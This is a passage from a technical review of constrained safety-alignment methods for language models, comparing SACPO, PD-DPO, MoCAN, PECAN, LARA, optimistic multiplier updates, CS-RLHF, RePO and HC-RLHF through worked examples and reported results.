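The reference model also cancels. Inverting both fractions and reversing the signs gives exactly the loss for SACPO's second step. SACPO's two factors separate at any λ, although Wei and colleagues distinguish their objective from SACPO's by saying that theirs works for any λ while SACPO requires the right one. When λ is fixed and SACPO uses DPO in both steps, the two methods are the same. PD-DPO adds a way to change λ.

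The method uses importance sampling to estimate the current policy's cost from the reference model's responses. It uses 1,024 stored examples, each with a prompt, two responses and their safety labels. It weights each response by π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so a response that the current policy is twice as likely to give as the reference model counts twice.

The weights can become extreme on long texts. If training raises the probability of each token by 2%, a 200-token response gets a weight of 52, and a few such responses can dominate the average. The labels are also coarser than the theory assumes. The proofs assume that annotators label each response many times, so the response's cost can be calculated from the share of "unsafe" labels. With a single label, the share is 0 or 1, so the researchers assign every unsafe response the same positive cost and every safe one the same negative cost.

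As a result, the limit no longer has a clear meaning. Wei and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with different limits and measured the results with the published Safe RLHF reward and cost models.

| Limit set in training | Measured cost | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | −12.23 | 1.45 |
| 1.20 | −10.06 | 2.36 |
| 1.24 | −7.40 | 4.06 |
| 1.28 | −3.02 | 6.36 |
| 1.40 | −0.84 | 8.06 |

Adjusting the limit works well for controlling the measured cost, but a developer can't tell in advance what cost a given limit will produce. A limit of 1.20 produces a measured cost of about −10, and raising the limit by 0.12 changes that cost by 9 points. Dai and colleagues recommended limits over weights because a limit is easier to interpret, and PD-DPO mostly loses that advantage.

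Its theoretical guarantee is more complete than those of the other methods. It bounds both the loss of helpfulness and the violation of the limit, and accounts for errors from finite preference data. The part of the bound due to adjusting λ shrinks with the square root of the number of updates. However, the guarantee applies to a random mixture of all the policies produced during training, and to policies stored as tables of probabilities, whereas developers usually deploy one neural network.

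Wei and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with λ fixed. Each cell gives the average cost, then the average reward.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.92, −5.27 | −3.19, −0.18 |
| SACPO | 0.22, −1.39 | −6.83, 2.29 |
| SafeDPO | −12.97, 1.11 | −8.06, 0.77 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | −5.64, 3.57 | −5.13, 4.83 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | −13.63, 2.65 | −8.33, 1.73 |
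| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | −16.07, 6.20 | −17.11, 3.19 |

PD-DPO with λ = 3 was about as safe as SafeDPO and somewhat more helpful on both models. Each result comes from a single training run, so it's hard to know how much of a gap of one or two points is chance.

Training settings are a likelier cause of the large gap between SACPO and PD-DPO on Llama 3 than the loss or λ. The two methods share the same loss, so it can't explain the gap. SACPO's setting of λ = 4 should have made it the safer of the two, yet its cost went up. The settings Wei and colleagues list show that PD-DPO updated the model after every 8 pairs per GPU and SACPO after every 32, so PD-DPO would make four times as many updates in one pass over the data.

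PD-IPO, which Wei and colleagues propose for preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, did best on safety for both models. It replaces the DPO-style loss with IPO's squared loss. It also needs much more information. To estimate how often each response would beat others from the reference model, it uses 1,000 comparisons per response, which is more than human annotators could supply.

In another experiment, the researchers trained π_r on 1% of the helpfulness data, or about 270 pairs, and then ran the second step as usual with λ = 3. Using 1% of the data instead of all of it lowered the reward from 0.14 to −0.69 and the cost from −10.60 to −12.12. Undertraining the first step therefore did fairly little damage here. But undertraining leaves π_r close to the starting model, so the experiment doesn't test the more dangerous error, in which the first step overshoots towards harmful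 answers.

The adaptive version's results give some support for changing λ during training. With a limit of 1.20, it reached nearly the same cost as the fixed λ = 3 run and scored 2.2 points higher on reward. But the adaptive run started from a policy already trained at λ = 2, so the extra training may explain the gain.

### How many training runs each method takes

None of these methods trains a critic. They differ in what else they remove, and the table includes Safe RLHF for comparison.

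| Method | Reward and cost models | Fresh responses | Multiplier | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Both | Throughout | Adapts | One PPO run per round |
| Constrained DPO | Both | 4,000 per update of λ | Adapts | One DPO run per value of λ |
| SACPO | Neither | None | Developer chooses | Two runs |
| SafeDPO | Neither | None | None, but has a margin | One run |
| PD-DPO, fixed | Neither | None | Developer chooses | Two runs |
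| PD-DPO, adaptive | Neither | None | Adapts | Two runs and a short third |

Constrained DPO saves the least. Liu and colleagues' settings allow 15 rounds, which would mean up to 15 DPO runs and 60,000 sampled responses, in addition to training the two score models. It mainly saves memory, because the runs happen one after another and the scores of the stored pairs never change, so it might suit a developer with one GPU and plenty of time.

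SACPO and fixed PD-DPO each need at least two training runs, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness run doesn't depend on λ, so a developer can reuse it, but each new λ requires another safety run. Trying four values of λ therefore takes five runs. SafeDPO needs a new run for each margin the developer wants to try, and Kim and colleagues also ran a supervised stage first. Huang and colleagues avoid repeated runs by calculating λ before they train the policy.

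Developers can train with these methods without a cost model, but they still need a cost model or a human judge to choose λ, a margin or PD-DPO's limit. To compare the resulting models, they have to generate responses from each one and judge how harmful those responses are. Wei and colleagues used Safe RLHF's cost model for this.

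## Computing the safety weight before training

Most of the methods that drop reinforcement learning still require developers to choose λ themselves or train a policy for each value they try. Huang and colleagues argue that neither is necessary. In the idealised problem, the right λ depends only on the reference model, the prompts, the two scores, β and the limit, so developers can estimate it from the reference model's responses before they train anything.

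### The dual function

For each λ, the dual function g(λ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. The derivation of the closed-form optimum already supplies this value: for one prompt, the best policy π_λ reaches β·log Z_λ(x), plus the constant λ·limit. Averaging over prompts gives

g(λ) = E_x[β·log Z_λ(x)] + λ·limit

Computing the sum Z_λ(x) exactly is infeasible, but the sum equals the average of exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) over responses from the reference model. The method is possible because a sample of those responses is enough to estimate this average.

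To find the slope of g, differentiate log Z_λ(x). Each exponential gains a factor of −c/β, and dividing by Z_λ(x) turns the reference model's probabilities into those of π_λ. The two βs cancel, which leaves

g′(λ) = limit − E[c(x, y)], with y sampled from π_λ

The slope of g at a given λ is how far the harm of the best policy for that λ is below the limit. It is negative when the policy is too harmful and positive when the policy is safer than it needs to be. Differentiating again gives Var(c)/β, the policy's sensitivity to λ. A variance can't be negative, so g is convex, and a search that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck away from the minimum.

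The minimum gives the right λ, which is unique if costs vary among the responses to at least some prompts. If all responses to each prompt had the same cost, reweighting them could not make the policy safer.

Suppose the limit in the two-response example is −0.5 instead of 0, with β = 1. Then g(λ) = log(½e^(2−λ) + ½e^λ) − 0.5λ.

| λ | g(λ) | Expected cost of the best policy | Slope of g |
|---|---|---|---|
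| 0 | 1.43 | 0.76 | −1.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 1.55 | 0.37 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −0.76 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.83 | −0.96 | 0.46 |

The minimum of g is at λ = 1.55, where the policy gives the full answer a quarter of the time. That policy's reward minus its KL penalty is 0.37, the same as the minimum of g, and no policy that meets the limit can do better.

With a real model, developers sample several responses to each prompt and score them once. For any λ, response i to a prompt then gets the weight

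w_i = exp((r_i − λc_i)/β) / Σ_j exp((r_j − λc_j)/β)

The weighted average of the costs, Σ w_i·c_i, estimates π_λ's expected cost on that prompt. Trying another λ, β or limit only requires recomputing the weights from the stored scores, which takes almost no time.

### Why one fixed weight is enough here

Calculating λ first and then training once resembles the "scalarization fallacy" that *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al.) warns against, the belief that the right multiplier is enough to find the right policy. The paper makes an exception only for limits so extreme that one score dominates.

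The warning holds for the two-response example without a KL penalty. The dual function becomes max(2 − λ, λ) + λ·limit, which has its minimum at a sharp corner at λ = 1 for every limit between −1 and 1. Limits of 0 and −0.5 therefore have the same optimal multiplier, although the first requires full answers half the time and the second a quarter of the time. At that multiplier, both mixtures get the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one the model learns.

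With the KL penalty, any policy π other than π_λ scores β·KL(π ‖ π_λ) lower than π_λ, so each λ has exactly one best policy. Training once at the right λ therefore gives the right policy, provided training finds the optimum. Moskovitz and colleagues' warning is correct for the problems they study but doesn't apply here.

When the penalty is weak, λ must still be precise. With β = 0.1, the right λ for a limit of −0.5 is 1.055, and rounding it to 1 would produce the policy for a limit of 0.

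### Training with and without score models

Huang and colleagues turn this into two algorithms. MoCAN, for developers who already have reward and cost models, has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score each one for reward and cost.
2. Find the λ that minimises the estimated dual function.
3. Relabel a set of response pairs according to r − λc.
4. Train the policy once on these pairs with the DPO loss.

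Constrained DPO also performs the last two steps for each λ, but MoCAN samples its preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model, as the theory requires, so β is still the weight on the KL penalty.

PECAN is for developers who have human preference pairs but no score models. They use DPO to train one model, π_r, on the helpfulness pairs and another, π_s, on the safety pairs. They then use β·log(π_r/π_ref) as the reward and β·log(π_s/π_ref) as the safety score. Each is missing a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels because PECAN sets its safety limit as a margin of improvement over the reference model.

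The rest of PECAN follows MoCAN. Its ideal final policy is proportional to π_r·(π_s/π_ref)^λ, which is also the ideal result of SACPO's two steps, but PECAN has a way to calculate λ. PECAN requires a third training run. It is "one-shot" only in the sense that developers can reuse π_r and π_s, so each new safety margin requires one more run.

### Predicted and measured safety

Huang and colleagues tested how well the calculation predicts the trained model's safety. They used a reproduction of Alpaca-7B to generate 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then scored the responses with the published reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. They solved for λ at eight safety margins, trained a MoCAN model for each, and measured how far each model's average cost on test prompts fell below the reference model's.

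| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

At λ = 0.1, the prediction is negative, so the limit allowed the model to become more harmful than the reference model, and it did. At λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the prediction lies below the interval, so the model was safer than predicted. At λ = 2, the prediction is at the very top of the interval, so the model was probably slightly less safe than predicted. The midpoints of the intervals are all within about 0.4 points of the predictions, over a range of almost 7 points.

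This is good evidence that a developer can choose a margin and get roughly that margin from a single training run. It is more direct than the evidence from Constrained DPO or SACPO. The intervals only account for chance in the evaluation, though, and a second training run at the same λ might give a different margin. The same cost model was also used to choose λ, label the pairs and measure the result. The test therefore checks whether training reaches the predicted score, and it can't detect harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe.

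Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the scores cause only small losses of helpfulness and small violations of the limit. But they measure those errors on the reference model's responses, and their bound on the losses and violations loosens as the trained policy moves away from the reference model. Over-optimisation happens as the policy moves away too, so the bound gives developers the least assurance when over-optimisation is a risk.

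With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN was the safest method at any given level of helpfulness in a comparison that included models trained with DPO for one goal alone and the released Beaver-v1. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this to PECAN's substitute scores, which predicted human preferences less reliably than the dedicated score models did. PECAN's sample responses also contain odd errors. When a user wanted to punch a colleague, its reply began "I don against advise" and then got the advice about violence backwards. The weaker KL penalty may have contributed, since that model used β = 0.025, a quarter of MoCAN's value.

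### How many responses the calculation needs

Developers who want to sample and score fewer than 128,000 responses can cut the number of prompts more safely than the number of responses per prompt. In Huang and colleagues' tests, λ stabilized with about 600 prompts when the margins were reasonably large, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially when the safety requirement was strict.

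λ comes out too high because reweighting can only choose among the responses in the sample. Imagine many prompts like the one in the example, a limit of −0.5 and two stored responses per prompt. For a quarter of the prompts both responses are full answers, so the estimated cost is 1 whatever λ is. For another quarter both are refusals, and the estimate is always −1. Only the other half can change, so the average can't fall below −0.5, and the search pushes λ towards infinity trying to reach it. With four responses per prompt, the answer is about 1.74 instead of 1.55. The resulting policy gives the full answer 18% of the time instead of 25%, which is safer than the limit requires but less helpful.

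A small β makes the problem worse. At β = 0.1, the value used in MoCAN, a response that scores 1 point higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight. The estimate for a prompt may then depend on one or two of its 128 responses. Adding responses improves the estimate only slowly. If net scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 responses is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. A plot of λ against sample size can therefore look flat before λ has settled.

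This also makes the good match between predicted and measured safety harder to interpret. A sample of 128 understates how far the ideal policy would move, and a short DPO run stops before reaching that policy, so the two shortfalls could partly offset each other. Developers would still get the safety they asked for, but the prediction might not match as well with a longer run or a larger network.

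### When the network can't match the ideal policy

The calculation of λ assumes that every policy is possible, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Adding a harmless prompt to the example shows how much this can matter. Answering it has r = 2, refusing it has r = 0, and both have c = −1. If the average c over the two prompts can be at most −0.75, the ideal policy answers the harmful prompt 25% of the time and the harmless one 88% of the time, and the right λ is again 1.55.

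Suppose the network can't distinguish the prompts, so it must answer both equally often. Training with λ = 1.55 makes it answer 61% of the time, and its average cost is −0.39, well over the limit. Meeting the limit requires λ = 3.10, at which the network answers each prompt 25% of the time. That value can't be calculated from the reference model's responses, because it depends on what the network can learn.

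Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, make this objection to one-shot methods. Several of them also developed MoCAN, and here they return to repeated updates. Their method trains the policy for the current λ, measures how far its average cost is from the limit, adjusts λ and trains again. In the example, it would measure an average cost of −0.39 and raise λ. The method resembles the loop in Constrained DPO, and the computation it needs also grows with the number of times it has to train the policy.

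Zhang and colleagues prove that this approach finds the best constrained policy up to an error that depends on how closely the network can approximate the ideal policies. The error is small if the network is flexible enough, but developers can't easily measure it for a real model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one-shot training fell short of small safety margins and overshot large ones. The results for MoCAN show a slight tendency in the opposite direction, so one-shot training doesn't seem to miss in a consistent way that developers could easily correct.

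The two-prompt network is an extreme case, and a language model with 7 billion parameters can tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. MoCAN's predictions were also fairly accurate even though Huang and colleagues trained only small adapters. A sensible compromise would be to start with the calculated λ, train once, and repeat only if the measured cost is too far from the limit.

### Applying the weight during generation

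Developers can also skip training. In Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), Chittepu and colleagues calculate λ from the same dual function and then use r − λc to choose among a frozen model's responses. With best-of-N sampling, the model generates N responses to each request, the reward and cost models score them, and the user sees the one with the highest r − λc.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) had already applied a dual method during generation, but it notes that solving for λ step by step takes too much computation to do while a user waits. LARA avoids this by calculating a single λ in advance for all prompts. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. The slope of g never decreases, so a binary search can find where the slope crosses zero. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and kept a value near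 the top of the resulting range as a precaution.

They tested a range of limits with Llama 3.2 3B and best-of-20 sampling.

| Limit | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | None |

The cost meets every limit down to −4.50 with little to spare, as it should with a well-chosen λ. The jump to 17.37 looks like the two-sample problem again. Even the safest of 20 responses has an average cost of about −4.5, so no λ can meet a lower limit. This restriction applies to frozen models with a fixed number of samples, because best-of-N can pick a rare safe response only if it appears, whereas training can make it common.

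The calculation describes a policy that chooses at random with the weights w_i, but best-of-N always takes the top score, so β has no effect on the choice. Chittepu and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they say that λ has its exact meaning for methods that choose among complete responses, such as best-of-N. In the two-response example with a limit of −0.5, best-of-20 at λ = 1.55 returns a refusal whenever one of the 20 responses is a refusal, and its cost is almost exactly −1. This is the problem that Moskovitz and colleagues describe, and it returns because the KL penalty isn't part of the final choice. The switch from answering to refusing happens at different values of λ for different real prompts, which smooths the average and probably explains why the costs in the table are so close to the limits. Picking one of the 20 at random with the weights w_i would follow the theory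 more closely.

The paper's guarantee doesn't help much with choosing a sample size either. Under it, the estimated λ approaches the right one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. But for the two-response example, with β = 1, 20 responses per prompt and a search between 0 and 2, the bound on the error in the slope is about a million, even though the error can't exceed 2 because the costs lie between −1 and 1.

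Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with trained models on 1,024 test prompts, scoring the responses with published reward and cost models and then with GPT-4o mini. By the reward and cost models' scores, best-of-20 with the calculated λ was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best overall balance. GPT-4o mini also rated Safe RLHF highest, and rated best-of-20 about the same as SafeDPO. However, its ratings of best-of-20 hardly differed between λ = 0, the calculated 0.6 and a deliberately excessive 2.0.

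The researchers attribute this to the judge, GPT-4o mini. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the score models, so it seems to have treated the two as one overall quality. That could plausibly explain why it missed a trade-off between them. But the evidence that the safety weight helps still rests on learned score models, which come from the same research group as the data used to train LARA's own reward and cost models.

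LARA can also steer generation one token at a time, but there λ is only a heuristic. The exact probability of the next token depends on the scores of every possible continuation, which nobody can compute. Two of the three token-level methods in the paper, ARGS and PARGS, score unfinished responses directly and did badly on helpfulness. CD-Q, which trains a network to predict the finished response's score, worked best. All three got lower helpfulness scores from the score models than the frozen model did without steering.

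Best-of-20 moves computation from training to use. Once developers have the scored responses, they can change the limit in a couple of minutes without updating the model's weights. But every request requires 20 responses and 40 scores, and the reward and cost models have to keep running alongside the language model. That could suit a developer who has few users or often changes the limit. For a busy chatbot with a settled limit, a single training run would soon require less computation overall.

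## Repairing the reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning has one advantage over its replacements, which is that it adjusts λ using fresh responses from the network being trained rather than a calculation about an ideal policy or a fixed set of stored pairs. Several groups have therefore kept the loop and tried to fix particular faults in it. Most of their fixes change only a few lines of the algorithm, but the evidence for them is uneven.

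### Optimistic updates

The policy and the multiplier cycle because each responds to the other's current position, which has changed by the time the response takes effect. An optimistic update allows for this by replacing the current gradient g with

2g − g_old = g + (g − g_old)

where g_old is the gradient from the previous step. The bracket is the gradient's latest change, so the rule assumes that the next change will be about the same. In the xy game, the updates become

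x_new = x − η(2y − y_old) and y_new = y + η(2x − x_old)

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution now shrinks by about 1% per step instead of growing by 1%. After one full turn of about 63 steps, the pair is 27% closer to the solution, whereas ordinary updates left it 37% further away.

Li and colleagues analyse a method that applies this correction to both the policy and λ, but in their language-model experiment they applied it only to λ. The table shows how much this matters in the xy game. It gives the long-run factor by which the squared distance changes per step, without a KL penalty and with βx²/2 as a simple stand-in for one.

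| Updates, with η = 0.1 | β = 0 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.010 | 1.005 |
| Optimistic for y only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Optimistic for both | 0.990 | 0.985 |

Correcting λ alone stops the pair from spiralling outwards but doesn't make it converge. With that correction, even a weak KL penalty makes the pair converge, including at β = 0.05, where ordinary updates still diverge.

Correcting λ alone is also an old idea, which control engineers call proportional-integral control. When we add up the corrected steps, most terms cancel, and λ reflects the total of all past violations plus the latest violation once more. If the cost drops from 2 points over the limit to exactly the limit, λ falls at once, whereas under the usual rule it would stay where it was. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed adding a proportional term in 2020 to fix the lag they had found in simulated robots.

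### What the convergence theorem covers

In each round of the full method, Li and colleagues first predict the next policy and the next λ, then use each prediction to update the other. Their theorem for ideal policies makes three assumptions: some policy beats every limit by a margin, the scores are bounded, and the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. With suitable step sizes, they prove that

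KL(π* ‖ π_t) + (λ* − λ_t)² ≤ C·ρ^(t−1)

where π* and λ* are the solution, C is a constant and ρ is below 1. If ρ were 0.99, the bound would halve every 69 steps. The result applies to the last iterate, so developers wouldn't have to average policies. But it requires a policy that can take the form of any distribution, and an exact solution to every update.

For neural networks, they prove only that the policy ends up near the best one the network can represent. The bound gains a second term, which approaches 2/(1 − ρ) times an error made at each step, or 200 times that error if ρ is 0.99. The per-step error depends partly on how far each computed weight is from its value under an exact update, summed over all the weights. An error of one millionth in each of 7 billion weights would add up to 7,000, so it is hard to say what the guarantee means for a model of that size. The theorem also assumes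 natural gradient steps, which take account of how each weight affects the policy's probabilities, while the experiments use PPO.

In a small example in the paper, with one prompt and two responses, ordinary updates diverge and optimistic ones converge. β is 0.05, and a limit allows the more rewarding response 30% of the time. The multiplier's step size is 0.6 and the variance of the costs is 0.21, so step size times variance divided by β is about 2.5. The earlier stability condition required a value below 1, so the ordinary method was bound to diverge. A step size below 0.24 would have met the condition without optimistic updates.

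The 7-billion-parameter experiment has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with PPO on about 27,000 prompts, using the published reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. They set the multiplier's learning rate to 0.5, compared with 0.01 and 0.04 in Safe RLHF, to put the ordinary method in "an unstable regime". In their plots, the optimistic version ended with higher reward and better safety, but they give no numbers for the gap. The experiment shows that optimism makes training more tolerant of a badly chosen learning rate, but not that it improves on the ordinary method with a well-chosen one.

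Correcting λ adds almost no overhead, since the algorithm only has to store one earlier number. A developer whose multiplier swings could reasonably try it first. The full method takes longer because it needs responses from the predicted policy as well as the current one, and sampling is already the slowest part of training.

### Penalising only the excess

A fixed penalty removes the multiplier update altogether. In an ordinary weighted sum, the weight has to be just right, because the policy keeps earning credit for lower cost even after it meets the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove that credit. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

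E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − κ·max(E[c(x, y)] − limit, 0)

where the weight κ stays fixed. The penalty is zero when the average cost is within the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. The two-response example, with β = 1 and a limit of 0, shows how much more forgiving this is.

| Weight on cost | Probability of full answer, weighted sum | Probability of full answer, penalty on excess |
|---|---|---|
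| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 30 | Almost 0 | 0.50 |

The optimal multiplier here is 1, and any κ of at least 1 gives the right policy. Going slightly over the limit raises the objective by one point for each extra point of harm, so a penalty at least that large removes the gain. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the general result that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions when κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty. Developers therefore need only an upper bound on λ, which is easier to find than λ itself. In the example, the bound calculated earlier from a policy that always refuses was 1.69.

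Pandit and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't involve the optimal multiplier. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, they conclude that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε when κ is at least R_max/ε. Their proof assumes that the best constrained policy has a non-negative expected reward. Without that assumption, the same argument needs κ to be at least 2R_max/ε. If R_max is 10 and ε is 0.1, κ would have to be at least 100 with the assumption or 200 without it. A tolerance of 0.1 isn't especially strict, because their cost score is a probability between 0 and 1.

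A large κ makes training jerky, although in theory developers could pick a huge value and stop tuning. Suppose a developer trains the two-response policy with gradient steps of size 0.1 on its log-odds, and the policy drifts just over the limit. The next step lowers the probability of a full answer from 50% to 49% if κ = 2, but to 19% if κ = 30. With κ = 30, the policy then takes about 25 steps to climb back before it drops again, so on average it refuses more than the limit requires. PPO's clip would soften the drop, but the push towards safety would still be far stronger than the push back towards full answers.

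The experiments fit this pattern. When Pandit and colleagues let the weight vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training, remained unsafe. A fixed weight of 30 made every response safe by their cost model's score, but many responses became much less helpful. They chose the final weight by trying several values and acknowledge that the best choice depends on the task. The weight therefore still needs tuning, but this is easier because slightly overshooting the right value does no harm in theory and probably not much in practice.

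They also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled responses, because they think the original reacts to alarming keywords. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a policy with each combination of them and had people judge the policies' responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
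| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty added 6 points of safety with the old cost model and 18 with the new one, so it helped more when the cost scores were good. This is the most direct test of the penalty on harmful text, but the prompts came from the researchers' own collection, which also supplied the new cost model's training data. Differences in scale also complicate the comparison, since a weight that suits scores between 0 and 1 may not suit scores that range over tens of points.

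On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF about 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. Against SACPO, the figures were 60% and 52%.

CS-RLHF saves little computation per run, so any significant saving has to come from needing fewer runs. It keeps PPO and the rest of Safe RLHF's policy training, and the multiplier update it removes took almost no time.

### When safe responses offset harmful ones

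Despite the word "certifiable" in its name, CS-RLHF still limits the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues note, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and illustrates it with two prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
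|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −10 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Cost above zero | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The average cost is −2.5, which is within a limit of 0, although the response to prompt 2 is harmful. Its cost could even double to 10 without breaking the limit. CS-RLHF's penalty would be zero here because it averages the costs before checking for an excess. Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) checks each response before averaging, so the very safe response can't offset the harmful one. Its objective is

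E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ·E[max(c(x, y), 0)]

RePO splits each batch into responses that the cost model scores as safe and those it scores as unsafe. Safe responses contribute only their reward objective to the update, so the policy gains nothing by making a safe answer more cautious. Unsafe responses contribute the same combination of reward and cost as in Safe RLHF. The weight λ then rises in proportion to the average violation.

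The weight λ never falls, so it can't cycle with the policy. But it keeps rising as long as violations occur, and they remain possible because a language model gives almost every response some small probability. In the two-response example with β = 1, the policy gives the full answer with probability σ(2 − λ), which is 12% at λ = 4 and 0.03% at λ = 10 but never zero. In a long enough run, λ will reach the ceiling that Peng and colleagues set for it, and RePO then trains with a fixed weight that developers chose in advance. A temporary burst of violations or cost-model errors also raises λ permanently.

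Peng and colleagues first trained a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost barely reduced the number of unsafe responses, while RePO clearly reduced it. In the main experiments of a 2025 revision of the paper, they trained Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the published Safe RLHF reward and cost models for the training and for the first three results in the table. GPT-4 judged safety separately on other sets of prompts.

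| Base model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
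| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF result on Llama is an example of compensation in a real model. Its average cost is almost 7 points below the limit, yet the cost model scores 23% of its responses as unsafe. RePO did better on safety for both base models without losing helpfulness. GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe, so a per-response penalty during training falls far short of guaranteeing that each response is safe.

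Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of checking each response separately, because they regard this as the main difference between the two methods. Another difference is that RePO's weight never falls, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier can. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used the released Safe RLHF model instead of training their own. A better test would lower Safe RLHF's average limit until the two methods had the same reward, then count the unsafe responses from each.

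RePO keeps the reward and cost models and both critics, so it needs as much memory as PPO-Lagrangian.

### Testing the model before release

An average can also meet the limit by luck, because training measures it on small batches. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deals with this in two stages. During training, the average cost plus a safety margin must stay below the limit:

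average cost + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ limit

After training, the researchers test the model on prompts they held back. They calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost, and if the bound is over the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

The margin is much larger in training than in the test. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 and the permitted chance of error is 10%. With batches of 64 and 4,000 held-out prompts, the formula gives K ≈ 0.69, so the average in training must be about 3.4 points below the limit. The margin in the test is only 0.1 points, so the larger margin in training makes the model likely to pass.

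Penalising the standard deviation also discourages compensation. If half of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. The penalty adds about 5.2, which brings the total to 2.7, so the model breaks a limit of 0 during training. It would still pass the final test, where the margin is about 0.15.

The method provably returns a model over the limit with probability at most δ, the chance of error that developers choose. This guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and it covers only one test of one model. If developers retrain and retest after each failure, the chance that an unsafe model eventually passes increases. For a model right at the limit, ten independent tests with δ = 0.1 would give a 65% chance of at least one pass.

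A more basic problem is that the cost limit of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model without Safe RLHF's safe-or-unsafe labels. The test can show with 90% confidence that the average score is below zero, but not that the model is safe. Training the cost model with these labels would fix this without changes to the rest of the method.

To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times with Qwen2 1.5B, using 1,000 training examples each time and δ = 0.1. Every model passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, barely enough to support a 10% claim. Because the test never rejected a model, the experiment mostly shows that the cautious training worked.

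GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts from two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, one trained with HC-RLHF and the other with Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness. The harmlessness result is close to what chance could produce. Besides the usual labels and score models, HC-RLHF's safety test needs held-out prompts and one response to each, which adds little to the work of training.

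### Estimating advantages without critics

HC-RLHF also uses no critics. It generates two responses to each prompt and uses each one's score as the baseline for the other. If the combined scores are 3 and 1, the advantages are 2 and −2. The method keeps a learned multiplier but removes the two networks that account for most of PPO-Lagrangian's extra memory.

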